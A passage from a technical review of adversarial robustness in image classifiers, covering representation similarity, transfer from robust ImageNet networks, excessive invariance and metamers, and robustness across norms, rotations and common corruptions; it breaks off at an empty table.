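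- Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two clouds of points, such as how they form clusters.

On ImageNet, representations became more alike by all four measures as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the Jaccard score correlated significantly with robustness for ordinary photographs. When images were rebuilt to contain only what one network uses, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. In Nanda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training similarly raised shared invariance but not CKA on ordinary images.

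The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2025 study are weak evidence about well-trained networks. A ResNet-50 trained at radius 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 78.7% and a robust accuracy of 37.7%, while Ilyas and colleagues reached 90.8% and 70.9% with the same architecture and radius. The ImageNet subset does not have this problem, but its results come from only four architectures, and their representations were already very similar.

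### Where the disagreement arises

Klabunde and colleagues attribute the differing predictions to the final classification layer. They first tested whether differences in the representations were the cause, using the ImageNet networks with a radius of 3. If they were, images on which the networks disagreed should have had less similar representations than images on which they agreed. On three of the four measures, the representations were more similar for the images with different predictions. The Jaccard score was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

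They then removed each network's classification layer, froze the rest and trained a new linear layer on the same ImageNet images for 30 epochs. The new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original robust ones did, and more than standard networks did, apart from pairs that included the weak ResNet-18. They were less accurate and somewhat less robust than the originals. Lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement, so the higher agreement is good evidence that similar representations can support similar predictions.

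It is less clear why the original classification layers differ. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that layers converge in order from first to last, so the representations become similar only late in training, when the classification layers have too little time left to converge. They did not track the layers during training to test this. They also describe no attack during retraining, so the new layers may agree because they learned from clean images, whereas the original ones had to fit perturbed images as well.

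### A ranking reversed by the choice of attack

A network's representation can also indicate how strongly an attack affects it. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared this kind of stability with robust accuracy in 48 small networks, each with two hidden layers and trained on only 1,000 MNIST images. Three networks had standard training. The other 45 had adversarial training at one of five strengths, with one of three single-step attacks: FGSM, an l_2 step along the gradient, or an attack named l_infinity. The l_infinity attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies it by ε. Only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by the full ε, so this attack uses far less of the perturbation allowed by the l_infinity bound than FGSM does.

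They measured how far each attack moved an image's representation, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. They also recorded how often the original image was still among the ten clean images nearest to its perturbed version.

The third kind of network lost the least accuracy when tested on the attack used in its own training. At ε = 16/255 it lost 8.9 percentage points, compared with 18.6 for FGSM training and 22.0 for l_2 training. But its representations were the least stable of the three on average across all the attacks, with the clean image staying among the ten nearest only 55% of the time. The networks trained with FGSM had the most stable representations.

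The reversal disappears when all the networks are tested against the same attack. The table gives their accuracies at ε = 16/255, or ε = 1.0 for the l_2 attack.

| Training | Under FGSM | Under the l_2 attack | Under the scaled-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| l_2 | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| Scaled gradient (named l_infinity) | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

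Networks trained on the scaled gradient have the lowest accuracy of the three defences in every column. They looked best when each network was tested on its own attack because the scaled gradient attack is so weak, with an average l_2 length of 0.32 compared with 1.33 for FGSM. Ismalej and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the test differs between networks in such a comparison.

Accuracy and stability can still improve by different amounts. Under FGSM at 32/255, training on the scaled gradient reduced the loss of accuracy by 16% and the displacement of the representation by 28%, compared with standard training. A smaller displacement can still move a representation across the decision boundary.

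Some of the instability comes from the way it was measured. The main results use the last hidden layer compressed from 64 dimensions to three. For the standard networks under FGSM at 16/255, the clean image was among the ten nearest 25% of the time in the compressed version and 87% of the time in the original layer. The study gives clear reason to test defences on different attacks, but it used small fully connected networks and single-step attacks, so it cannot establish whether stable representations are a useful sign of robustness in photograph classifiers trained with PGD.

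### Transfer to new datasets

Replacing the classification layer of a frozen network is also the simplest form of transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset is reused for another dataset. In earlier research, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually transferred better, which suggests that robust networks, which are less accurate, should transfer worse.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. They trained four ResNet-type architectures on ImageNet with various l_2 radii and transferred them to 12 smaller datasets, either by training only a new linear classifier on the last representation (fixed-feature transfer) or by updating all the weights (full-network transfer). For each dataset they chose the best radius and architecture in one set of runs and measured accuracy in ten others, so that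 robust networks would not win just because there were more of them to choose from.

| New dataset | Fixed-feature, standard | Fixed-feature, robust | Full-network, standard | Full-network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Car models | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
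| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Mean of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With fixed features, the robust networks had higher average accuracy on each of the 12 datasets, though the difference was less than 0.3 points on three of them. The average gain was 5.2 points, or 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. When training updated the whole network, the average gain shrank to about 0.7 points. Robust networks were also better starting points for object detection and for outlining individual objects. According to Salman and colleagues, a concurrent study by Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions.

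Salman and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that adversarial training trades some accuracy for robustness. In one architecture, a training radius of 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among architectures trained at that radius, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, and the correlation was stronger than among standard networks. The advantage of robust networks grew with width, because their transfer accuracy kept rising while that of standard networks levelled off or fell.

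Reduced reliance on texture does not seem to fully explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which teaches them to ignore texture. Adversarially trained networks transferred better than these on every dataset in the comparison, and the reason remained an open question. The experiments used only ResNet-type networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they do not show whether the advantage extends to transformers pretrained on much larger collections.

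### How the radius affects transfer

The best training radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues think the best radius depends on how fine the distinctions between classes are. Suppose one pixel determines the class, with a value of 0 for one class and δ for the other. A network trained to ignore changes of length ε cannot be expected to represent this difference if δ is smaller than ε. Telling similar aircraft apart may depend on such small differences.

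Image resolution matters for the same reason. Before transfer, Salman and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images to ImageNet size, which turns each pixel into a block of about 7 × 7 pixels. The same change to one original pixel then covers about 49 pixels, so its l_2 norm is about seven times as large. A radius of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to about 0.43 on the original, close to the usual CIFAR radius of 0.5.

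To test the explanation, they shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The relationship between radius and transfer accuracy was then almost the same on every dataset as it had been on CIFAR. They regard this as support rather than proof, since resolution is only a crude proxy for how fine the distinctions are.

A network that is more accurate on a new dataset can still be less robust there. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) transferred a robust ImageNet network to the CIFAR datasets and compared it with networks adversarially trained on CIFAR from scratch. The transferred networks had considerably higher clean accuracy but were less robust. With very few training images per class, they did better on both measures. Continuing adversarial training on the new dataset can increase robustness but takes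 more computation.

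## Which invariances the network acquires

Adversarial training pushes a network to assign the same label to every image in the l_p ball around each training image, which is correct only if all those images belong to the same class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 from MNIST into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. A network that has learned to ignore changes of that size will still classify the altered image as a 3.

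### Two opposite errors

An ordinary adversarial example exposes excessive sensitivity, where the network's answer changes although people still see the same thing. Excessive invariance is the opposite error, where the network keeps its answer although people see something different. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called images that expose this error invariance-based adversarial examples.

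The same misclassified image can illustrate either error, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose people see a cat and the network answers "dog". The network has reacted to an irrelevant change if the starting image was a cat picture it classifies correctly, but it has ignored a relevant change if the starting image was a dog picture. To separate the errors, researchers have to fix the starting image and add a condition. Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change, while Jacobsen and colleagues require the network's activations to stay the same.

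### New pictures with the old class scores

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which can run backwards from its output to the image. Its output therefore has as many values as its input. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these values are the class scores, and the classifier does not use the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the unused values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first.

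The network's ImageNet error rate of 29.5% was not unusually high, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50. Jacobsen and colleagues got nearly the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152 by using gradient descent to match the scores. All these networks had standard training, so excessive invariance can occur without adversarial training.

They hold the cross-entropy loss responsible. Let s be the class scores, n the unused values and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Because an invertible network loses nothing, the information that an image x carries about its label y splits into two parts:

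I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

Training with cross-entropy raises I(y; s), the mutual information between the label y and the network's scores s. Once the scores predict the label, the loss does not reward using further evidence, even if the unused values n contain plenty of it. On MNIST, a separate classifier given only n was more accurate than the network's scores.

The proposed remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from n, and trains the network to make that classifier fail, so all the evidence for the label has to go into the scores. With this loss, swapping the unused values between two MNIST digits changed only the style of the handwriting. For a harder test, Jacobsen and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training images, either a single pixel whose position indicated the digit or a background texture specific to each digit. They then removed the pixel from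 the test images or assigned the textures at random.

| Network and loss | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The reported improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points compare the new loss with the ResNet. On the same architecture, the new loss lowered the error rate by 22 and 14 points. This supports the explanation, but more than half of the errors remained. Either cross-entropy is not the only cause, or the new loss does not fully remove the effect of cross-entropy.

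Adversarial training normally keeps the cross-entropy loss, and with it this lack of incentive. It also adds a demand for invariance inside the ball.

### A small change that gives a digit a new label

Tramèr and colleagues tested how training for constant predictions within an l_p ball affects MNIST networks. They looked for images that lie within a fixed distance of a test digit but that people read as a different digit. Without the distance limit, any digit the network misclassifies would count.

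They used two limits, the l_infinity norm and the l_0 norm, which counts the changed pixels however large each change is. Their program proceeded as follows:

1. Take the training images of other classes and make many copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These changes normally leave the label intact.
2. Find the copy closest to the test digit. For the l_infinity attack, consider only target digits that tend to give convincing results, such as a 4 or a 7 for a 1.
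3. For the l_infinity attack, move each pixel of the test digit towards the copy by at most ε.
4. For the l_0 attack, group the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range into clusters. Apply different subsets of the clusters and let a generative model pick the most plausible result. This halved the number of changed pixels on average.

The program does not use the network under test, so the same images can test any network. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

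Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. They all gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

| Limit | Relabelled, made by program | Relabelled, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l_0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l_infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

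The l_infinity radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but they are common on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white. At 0.4, a perturbation can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black around it from 0 to 0.4, leaving a contrast of only 0.2. At 0.3, the remaining contrast is at least 0.4.

### What robust and certified networks answer

The next table gives the share of relabelled images on which each network's prediction matched people's new label. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that does not rely on adversarial training.

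| Images | Standard training | Adversarial, l_infinity, 0.3 | Adversarial, l_2, 2 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| l_0 | 80% | 56% | 27% | 47% |
| l_infinity, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| l_infinity, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% | 8% |

Every robust network did worse than the standard one. The l_infinity rows are based on only about 21 and 37 images, so small differences between the robust networks mean little, but the gap between them and the standard network is large. The standard network was also unreliable, missing the new label on two thirds of the images at 0.3. Agreement was higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter a network's answer.

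Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified network, which has a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no perturbation within an l_infinity radius of 0.4 can change its correct answer. On the 100 images that the program had made at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%, almost exactly the share of images whose label people had not changed. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even under some perturbations that change the right answer.

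Agreement with people on the relabelled images fell as the training radius grew, both in a series of networks trained with l_infinity radii up to 0.4 and in another trained with l_1 radii up to 15. A smaller radius reduces the problem but does not remove it, since even a network trained at a radius of 0.1 did worse than one given standard training. Robustness does not extend far beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 and 7% at 0.4. The unwanted invariance extends further, because a network trained at 0.2 did worse than the standard network on images altered by 0.3 or more.

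### Why one radius cannot fit every image

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the image x a different recognisable label. Training with a radius larger than ε*(x) teaches the network a wrong label for some image within that radius of x, but with a smaller radius the network may still react to harmless changes slightly larger than the radius.

This distance differs from image to image. In the human study, hand edits within 0.3 relabelled 26% of the digits, so that radius is too large for about a quarter of them. For another 12%, hand edits failed to change the label even within 0.4. If ε* is 0.25 for one digit and 0.45 for another, a radius of 0.35 is too large for the first and too small for the second. Lowering the radius to 0.25 protects the first digit's label but excludes almost half of the range over which the second could safely be robust. Photographs vary in the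 same way, because covering a small object takes a much smaller perturbation than covering a large one.

A separate radius for each image would solve only part of the problem, because the ball has the same shape for every image. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation with an l_2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. An l_2 ball centered on the original photograph and large enough to contain the noisy goldfinch therefore also contains the pineapple.

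A better measure of distance would put every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given the measure and one labelled example per class, a program could classify any image by finding the nearest example.

### Overly robust features

The certified network had at least 87% robust accuracy by the dataset's labels, although one would expect adversarial training at a large radius to lower accuracy on test images if it teaches wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by overly robust features, which predict the dataset's labels and persist under perturbations large enough to change what people see.

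In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is fairly predictive of whether a digit is an 8, although it is a weak predictor in general because people write with thick and thin pens. On black and white images, no change of 0.4 can push a pixel across 0.5, so the count is also completely robust at that radius.

Their formal model adapts the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The true label z is +1 or −1, and the features are

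- x_1 = z/2, which defines the true label through its sign;
- x_2, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise;
- d further features, each normally distributed with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x_2 matches the label only 50.5% of the time. Collecting a dataset removes unusual inputs, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x_2 matches the label 95.5% of the time.

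A change just above 0.5 in x_1 reverses the true label, while reversing x_2 takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only x_2 therefore has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − α/2, or 95% here, at an l_infinity radius of 0.99. Measured against the true labels of the perturbed inputs, its accuracy is zero, because an attacker can always flip x_1 without changing the classifier's answer. The most accurate classifier on clean data is too sensitive instead, because it also uses the d weak features, and a perturbation of order 1/√d is enough to make it misclassify.

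Below a radius of 0.5, x_1 is robust and correct. Above it, training keeps the old label on inputs whose true label has changed, and x_1 becomes evidence for the wrong answer. The model shows how a robust classifier can score well on a dataset for the wrong reason. The certified network's success on new test images implies that MNIST contains some features of this kind, but the model does not prove that every excessively invariant network has learned one.

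To break the accidental correlation, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker that rotated and shifted each digit before adding an l_infinity perturbation. High robust accuracy at large radii became harder to reach, as expected if the labels at those radii are wrong. These networks agreed with people more often than networks from ordinary adversarial training at the same radius, but those trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than the standard network did.

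### Distant images and nearby labels

Yang and colleagues (2020) measured distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found them well above the usual perturbation radii. This is consistent with the existence of relabelled images inside the ball, because the study compared only images in the datasets.

The MNIST 7 and 9 that Goodfellow compared are almost 1 apart in l_infinity distance because some pixel is white in one and black in the other. A digit altered to change its label can have grey strokes instead. If its new strokes have a brightness of 0.4 and its old ones have faded to 0.6, it is only 0.4 from the original. People can read it, but MNIST contains no such digits, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that even an unlimited supply of MNIST images might not include any. Photographs of different classes are also far apart because they differ in background, lighting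 and pose as well as in the object, whereas someone altering a photograph can change only the object.

The distance between classes in a dataset shows whether a network can fit the training labels at a given radius, but not whether those labels are correct for every input within that radius of a training example.

For natural images, most known perturbations that change the class people see are larger than the standard radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, and another study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Some defences have been trained at 32/255, a radius at which Tsipras and colleagues could turn one class into another. Such changes are much rarer at 8/255, although researchers have since found attack images within that radius that people also misclassify.

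### Rebuilding images from representations

Adversarial training makes the network's answer more invariant within a limited distance of an image, but far from the training images it appears to remove invariances that people do not share.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied these invariances with representation inversion, the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild training images. They changed a source image so that its representation would match that of an unrelated target image. With a standard ResNet-50, the resulting image usually still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. When they used a network adversarially trained in an l_2 ball, the image looked like the target, whatever the source. The robust network also reproduced random patterns and photographs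 of classes absent from the training data, so its representation had captured more than it needed to tell the training classes apart.

They then limited how far, in l_2 distance, the image could move from the source. A small change was enough to bring the standard network's representation close to the target's. For the robust network, the match stayed poor until the limit was much larger than the training radius. Training constrains the network only within that radius of each training image, so the poor match at larger distances is not a direct consequence of it.

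Like Tsipras and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues see adversarial training as a way to give a network invariances that people have. They call this a prior, an assumption made in advance about which features the network should learn, and compare it to convolutional layers, which make a network less sensitive to where an object appears. The argument depends on people ignoring the perturbations in the chosen ball, a condition that fails in the MNIST experiments.

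Tramèr and colleagues see no conflict between the two results. Their result concerns the network's final answer under a bounded change, and that answer can be too invariant even when the network's representation keeps distant images apart. However, Engstrom and colleagues judged the similarity of their images by eye, so the experiment does not measure how often other people would recognise them.

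### Metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made that measurement in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Like Nanda and colleagues, they adjusted random noise until a network represented it almost exactly as it did a natural image. They did this for one layer at a time and called the result a metamer. About 20 people per experiment then assigned each metamer to one of 16 classes, so guessing would give 6% correct.

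A metamer counted only if the network assigned it to the same class as the original image and its activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of two random images match each other. If a network's invariances were like people's, people should recognise its metamers.

Human observers recognised metamers from the early layers of ten networks with standard training, and these metamers closely resembled the originals. Recognition declined through the layers and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The pattern was the same for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on images with altered textures, so a preference for texture over shape does not explain the mismatch between people and networks.

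Adversarial training made metamers from the later layers significantly more recognisable to people in all five networks that Feather and colleagues first tested. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Forcing the metamers of a standard network to be smooth helped, but less than adversarial training. People still recognised late-layer metamers of adversarially trained networks less well than natural images. The small number of answers to choose from also makes recognition look better than it is.

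More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, mostly because networks with adversarial training differed from those without it. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, although a sample of this size could miss a moderate relationship. Two equally robust variants of AlexNet also differed in how recognisable their metamers were. One filters out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other begins with a stage modelled on the visual cortex. The filtering network's metamers were much more recognisable, mainly in its middle layers.

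Robustness does not imply recognisable metamers, nor do recognisable metamers imply robustness. A network is robust if it gives the right label to every image that people cannot distinguish from the original. Metamers are images that the network cannot distinguish from the original, and they are recognisable if people label them correctly.

Many of the invariances that people don't share are specific to a single network. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those of adversarially trained networks. Across all layers and networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes peculiarities of the individual network instead of adding new invariances. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding of greater shared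 invariance in robust networks.

The invariances also depend on where training applies the perturbation. In speech recognition networks, adversarial training made metamers more recognisable when it perturbed the output of a simulated inner ear than when it perturbed the sound wave. Bounding perturbations in a space closer to human perception may therefore produce invariances more like those of humans. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar partial success in graph neural networks, where changes to architecture and training reduced excessive invariance without eliminating it.

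### Metamers for several networks at once

If the unrecognisable part of a metamer comes from one network's peculiarities, matching several networks together should remove much of it. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted an image for ten steps on one ImageNet network, ten on the next, and so on, for 40,000 steps in total, matching layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

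At 80%, metamers from single networks were still unrecognisable, but those from a group of four standard convolutional networks and a group of three robust networks were recognisable. The robust groups gave the clearest images. Convolutional networks therefore share invariances that look fairly human even without adversarial training, although each also has many of its own.

Transformers behaved differently, which shows that adversarial training does not lead every architecture to the same invariances. Robust transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other networks often misclassified, while standard transformers' metamers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable.

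Lukas and colleagues scored recognisability with about 25 other networks rather than people. Feather and colleagues' correlation makes this a reasonable substitute, but it is least reliable for the robust transformers, whose images look natural but still score poorly. A layer at 80% depth also comes before the final layers, where Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch, so the results do not show that combining networks closes the gap.

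### How much of image space one class occupies

A network's invariances can also be measured by the variety of images it confidently assigns to one class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled such images for 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They started from random noise and changed it by gradient ascent until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%.

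They used the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², to estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, where λ_i is the variance of the samples along the i-th principal direction. The ratio is 3,072 if CIFAR-sized images vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one.

| Images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 |
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 |
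| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 |

More robust networks had lower values, but the values for a network with 43% robust accuracy still ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 across classes, and its samples looked like noise. Samples were recognisable only for the most robust networks, in the classes with the lowest values. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these classes were horse, dog and deer, with values of 140, 133 and 80.

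The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Random noise has a participation ratio near 3,072, and a standard network confidently classifies noise as a cat after only a tiny change, so the value of 3,060 largely reflects the starting images. The figure for natural images covers only photographs in the dataset, while people would also recognise drawings of cats, cats in odd colours and cats under heavy noise. The samples still show that standard networks confidently assign near-random noise to any class, and that the most robust networks have lost much, but not all, of this invariance.

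## Perturbations outside the training ball

In use, a classifier also encounters changes outside its training ball, and adversarial training helps with only some of them. A network trained on tiny perturbations is more robust to random noise with a norm 20 to 50 times as large. The same training gives much less protection against attacks bounded in a different norm and almost none against small rotations. It can lower accuracy on foggy images and on objects in unusual surroundings.

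### Attacks in another norm

The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem are fragile in the l_infinity norm but robust in the l_1 norm. Shifting all 10,000 of them by 0.06, which makes them typical of the other class, requires a perturbation with an l_1 norm of 600. Flipping the sign of x_1, the feature that matches the label 95% of the time, requires an l_1 norm of only 2.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no classifier for this problem can resist both attacks. After the l_infinity attack, an input of class +1 has an x_1 that still indicates +1 but weak features that look like those of class −1. An input of class −1 has the same distribution after the l_1 attack. A classifier cannot distinguish the two, so any answer it gives is right for one class and wrong for the other, and its accuracies under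 the two attacks add up to 100%. A classifier that uses only x_1 scores 95% under the l_infinity attack and 5% under the l_1 attack, while one that averages the weak features scores about 0.1% and 99.9%. The mean is always 50%, the same as for a classifier that gives every input the same answer.

To see how far this holds for real images, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several attacks at once, running one attack per norm on each training image. Their "max" method trains on the perturbed image with the highest loss, while their "avg" method trains on all the perturbed images and averages the losses. The computation for both grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The steepest l_1 step changes only one pixel value at a time, so they also developed a faster l_1 attack that changes many of the values with the largest gradients together.

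The last column of the next table gives the union accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | l_infinity, 4/255 | l_1, 7.8 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l_infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l_1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
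| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness transferred much better from l_1 to l_infinity than the other way round. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, one network could match both specialists and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The "max" network fell about five points short, so the two do conflict on CIFAR-10, but far less than in the theorem. Both combined networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not find features that resist both attacks.

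The conflict was more severe on MNIST, with three norms.

| Training on MNIST | l_infinity, 0.3 | l_1, 10 | l_2, 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l_1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l_2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, "max" | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The weights of the l_infinity network explain its low scores in the other norms. Three filters dominate its first layer, and they respond only to pixel values above about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a perturbation of at most 0.3 cannot activate these filters, but an l_1 or l_2 attack can push a few pixels well past the threshold. The network is therefore insensitive to changes up to the size used in training, but this invariance ends abruptly beyond that size. The filters also cause gradient masking. Accuracy was 78.1% under l_2 PGD but 14.0%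 under an attack that uses only the network's decisions. The networks trained on all three norms learned similar filters, which partly explains their low union accuracy.

### What later multi-norm training has reached

Networks trained in one norm still have this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models in several norms. Their average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 percentage points below their l_infinity accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it. In the individual model profiles, l_1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained in the l_infinity norm.

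Training methods designed for several norms have improved gradually. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a model that chooses how to use its several expert networks for each input. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy over l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks was 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for MSD, an earlier multi-norm method. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its union accuracy was 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD, and its clean accuracy was 73.58%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-norm method. It claims the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for radii of 8/255 in the l_infinity norm, 1.5 in l_2 and 12 in l_1. These radii are larger than those of Tramèr and Boneh, so the results are not directly comparable with theirs.

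### Rotations and translations

A slight rotation or shift usually takes a picture far outside the l_p ball. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that rotations and shifts fool standard networks, and that ordinary data augmentation protects against them only a little. They also found that gradient-based searches do not reliably find the most damaging rotation or shift. Tramèr and Boneh therefore tested their networks on a full grid of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels.

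On CIFAR-10, a standard network classified 5.9% of images correctly under the worst-case rotation and translation. Training with an l_infinity radius of 4/255 raised this only to about 9%. Training on rotations and translations raised it to about 83%, but the network had 0.0% accuracy under the l_infinity attack. With "max" training on both, the network classified 65.7% of images correctly under both attacks, compared with 71.0% if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict.

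Tramèr and Boneh's theory also covers this case, with the features of the artificial problem arranged in a grid, like pixels, and the strong feature able to move to any of N positions (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels). A classifier that relies on the strong feature being in its usual place fails when it moves. Ignoring all N positions prevents this failure but leaves only the weak features, which an l_infinity attack can reverse. For large N, no classifier can have an average error much below one half under the two attacks. The measured conflict is again much smaller, perhaps because the parts of a real object move together, whereas only one feature in this model has a meaningful position.

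An attacker can also combine the two, for example by rotating an image half as far and then adding a perturbation with half the usual radius. Such mixtures lowered the "max" network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing l_infinity and l_1 perturbations lowered it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The linear formula explains the difference. A mixture of two l_p perturbations lowers a linear classifier's margin by at most a weighted average of their full-strength effects, which cannot exceed the larger effect. Moving the image has no such limit, because it changes which pixel each weight multiplies.

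*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks, starting from a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust in the l_infinity norm. Training on l_p attacks made the network more robust to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or orientation, while training on most semantic attacks made it less robust to l_p attacks. This asymmetry may be partly due to the starting network, which already had l_p robustness to lose.

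### Noise, blur and fog

Common corruptions are changes that arise without an attacker, such as blur, sensor noise and bad weather. The benchmark CIFAR-10-C applies 15 of them to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps. For example, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that l_infinity training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fog or low contrast.

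Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, attributed much of the disagreement to the training radius, which earlier researchers had often left unadjusted when they tested published networks. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% after standard training, 82.7% after adversarial training with an l_infinity radius of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. Their results for l_2 training show that the effect also depends on the type of corruption.

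| Corruption | Standard | l_2 radius 0.1 | l_2 radius 0.5 | l_2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
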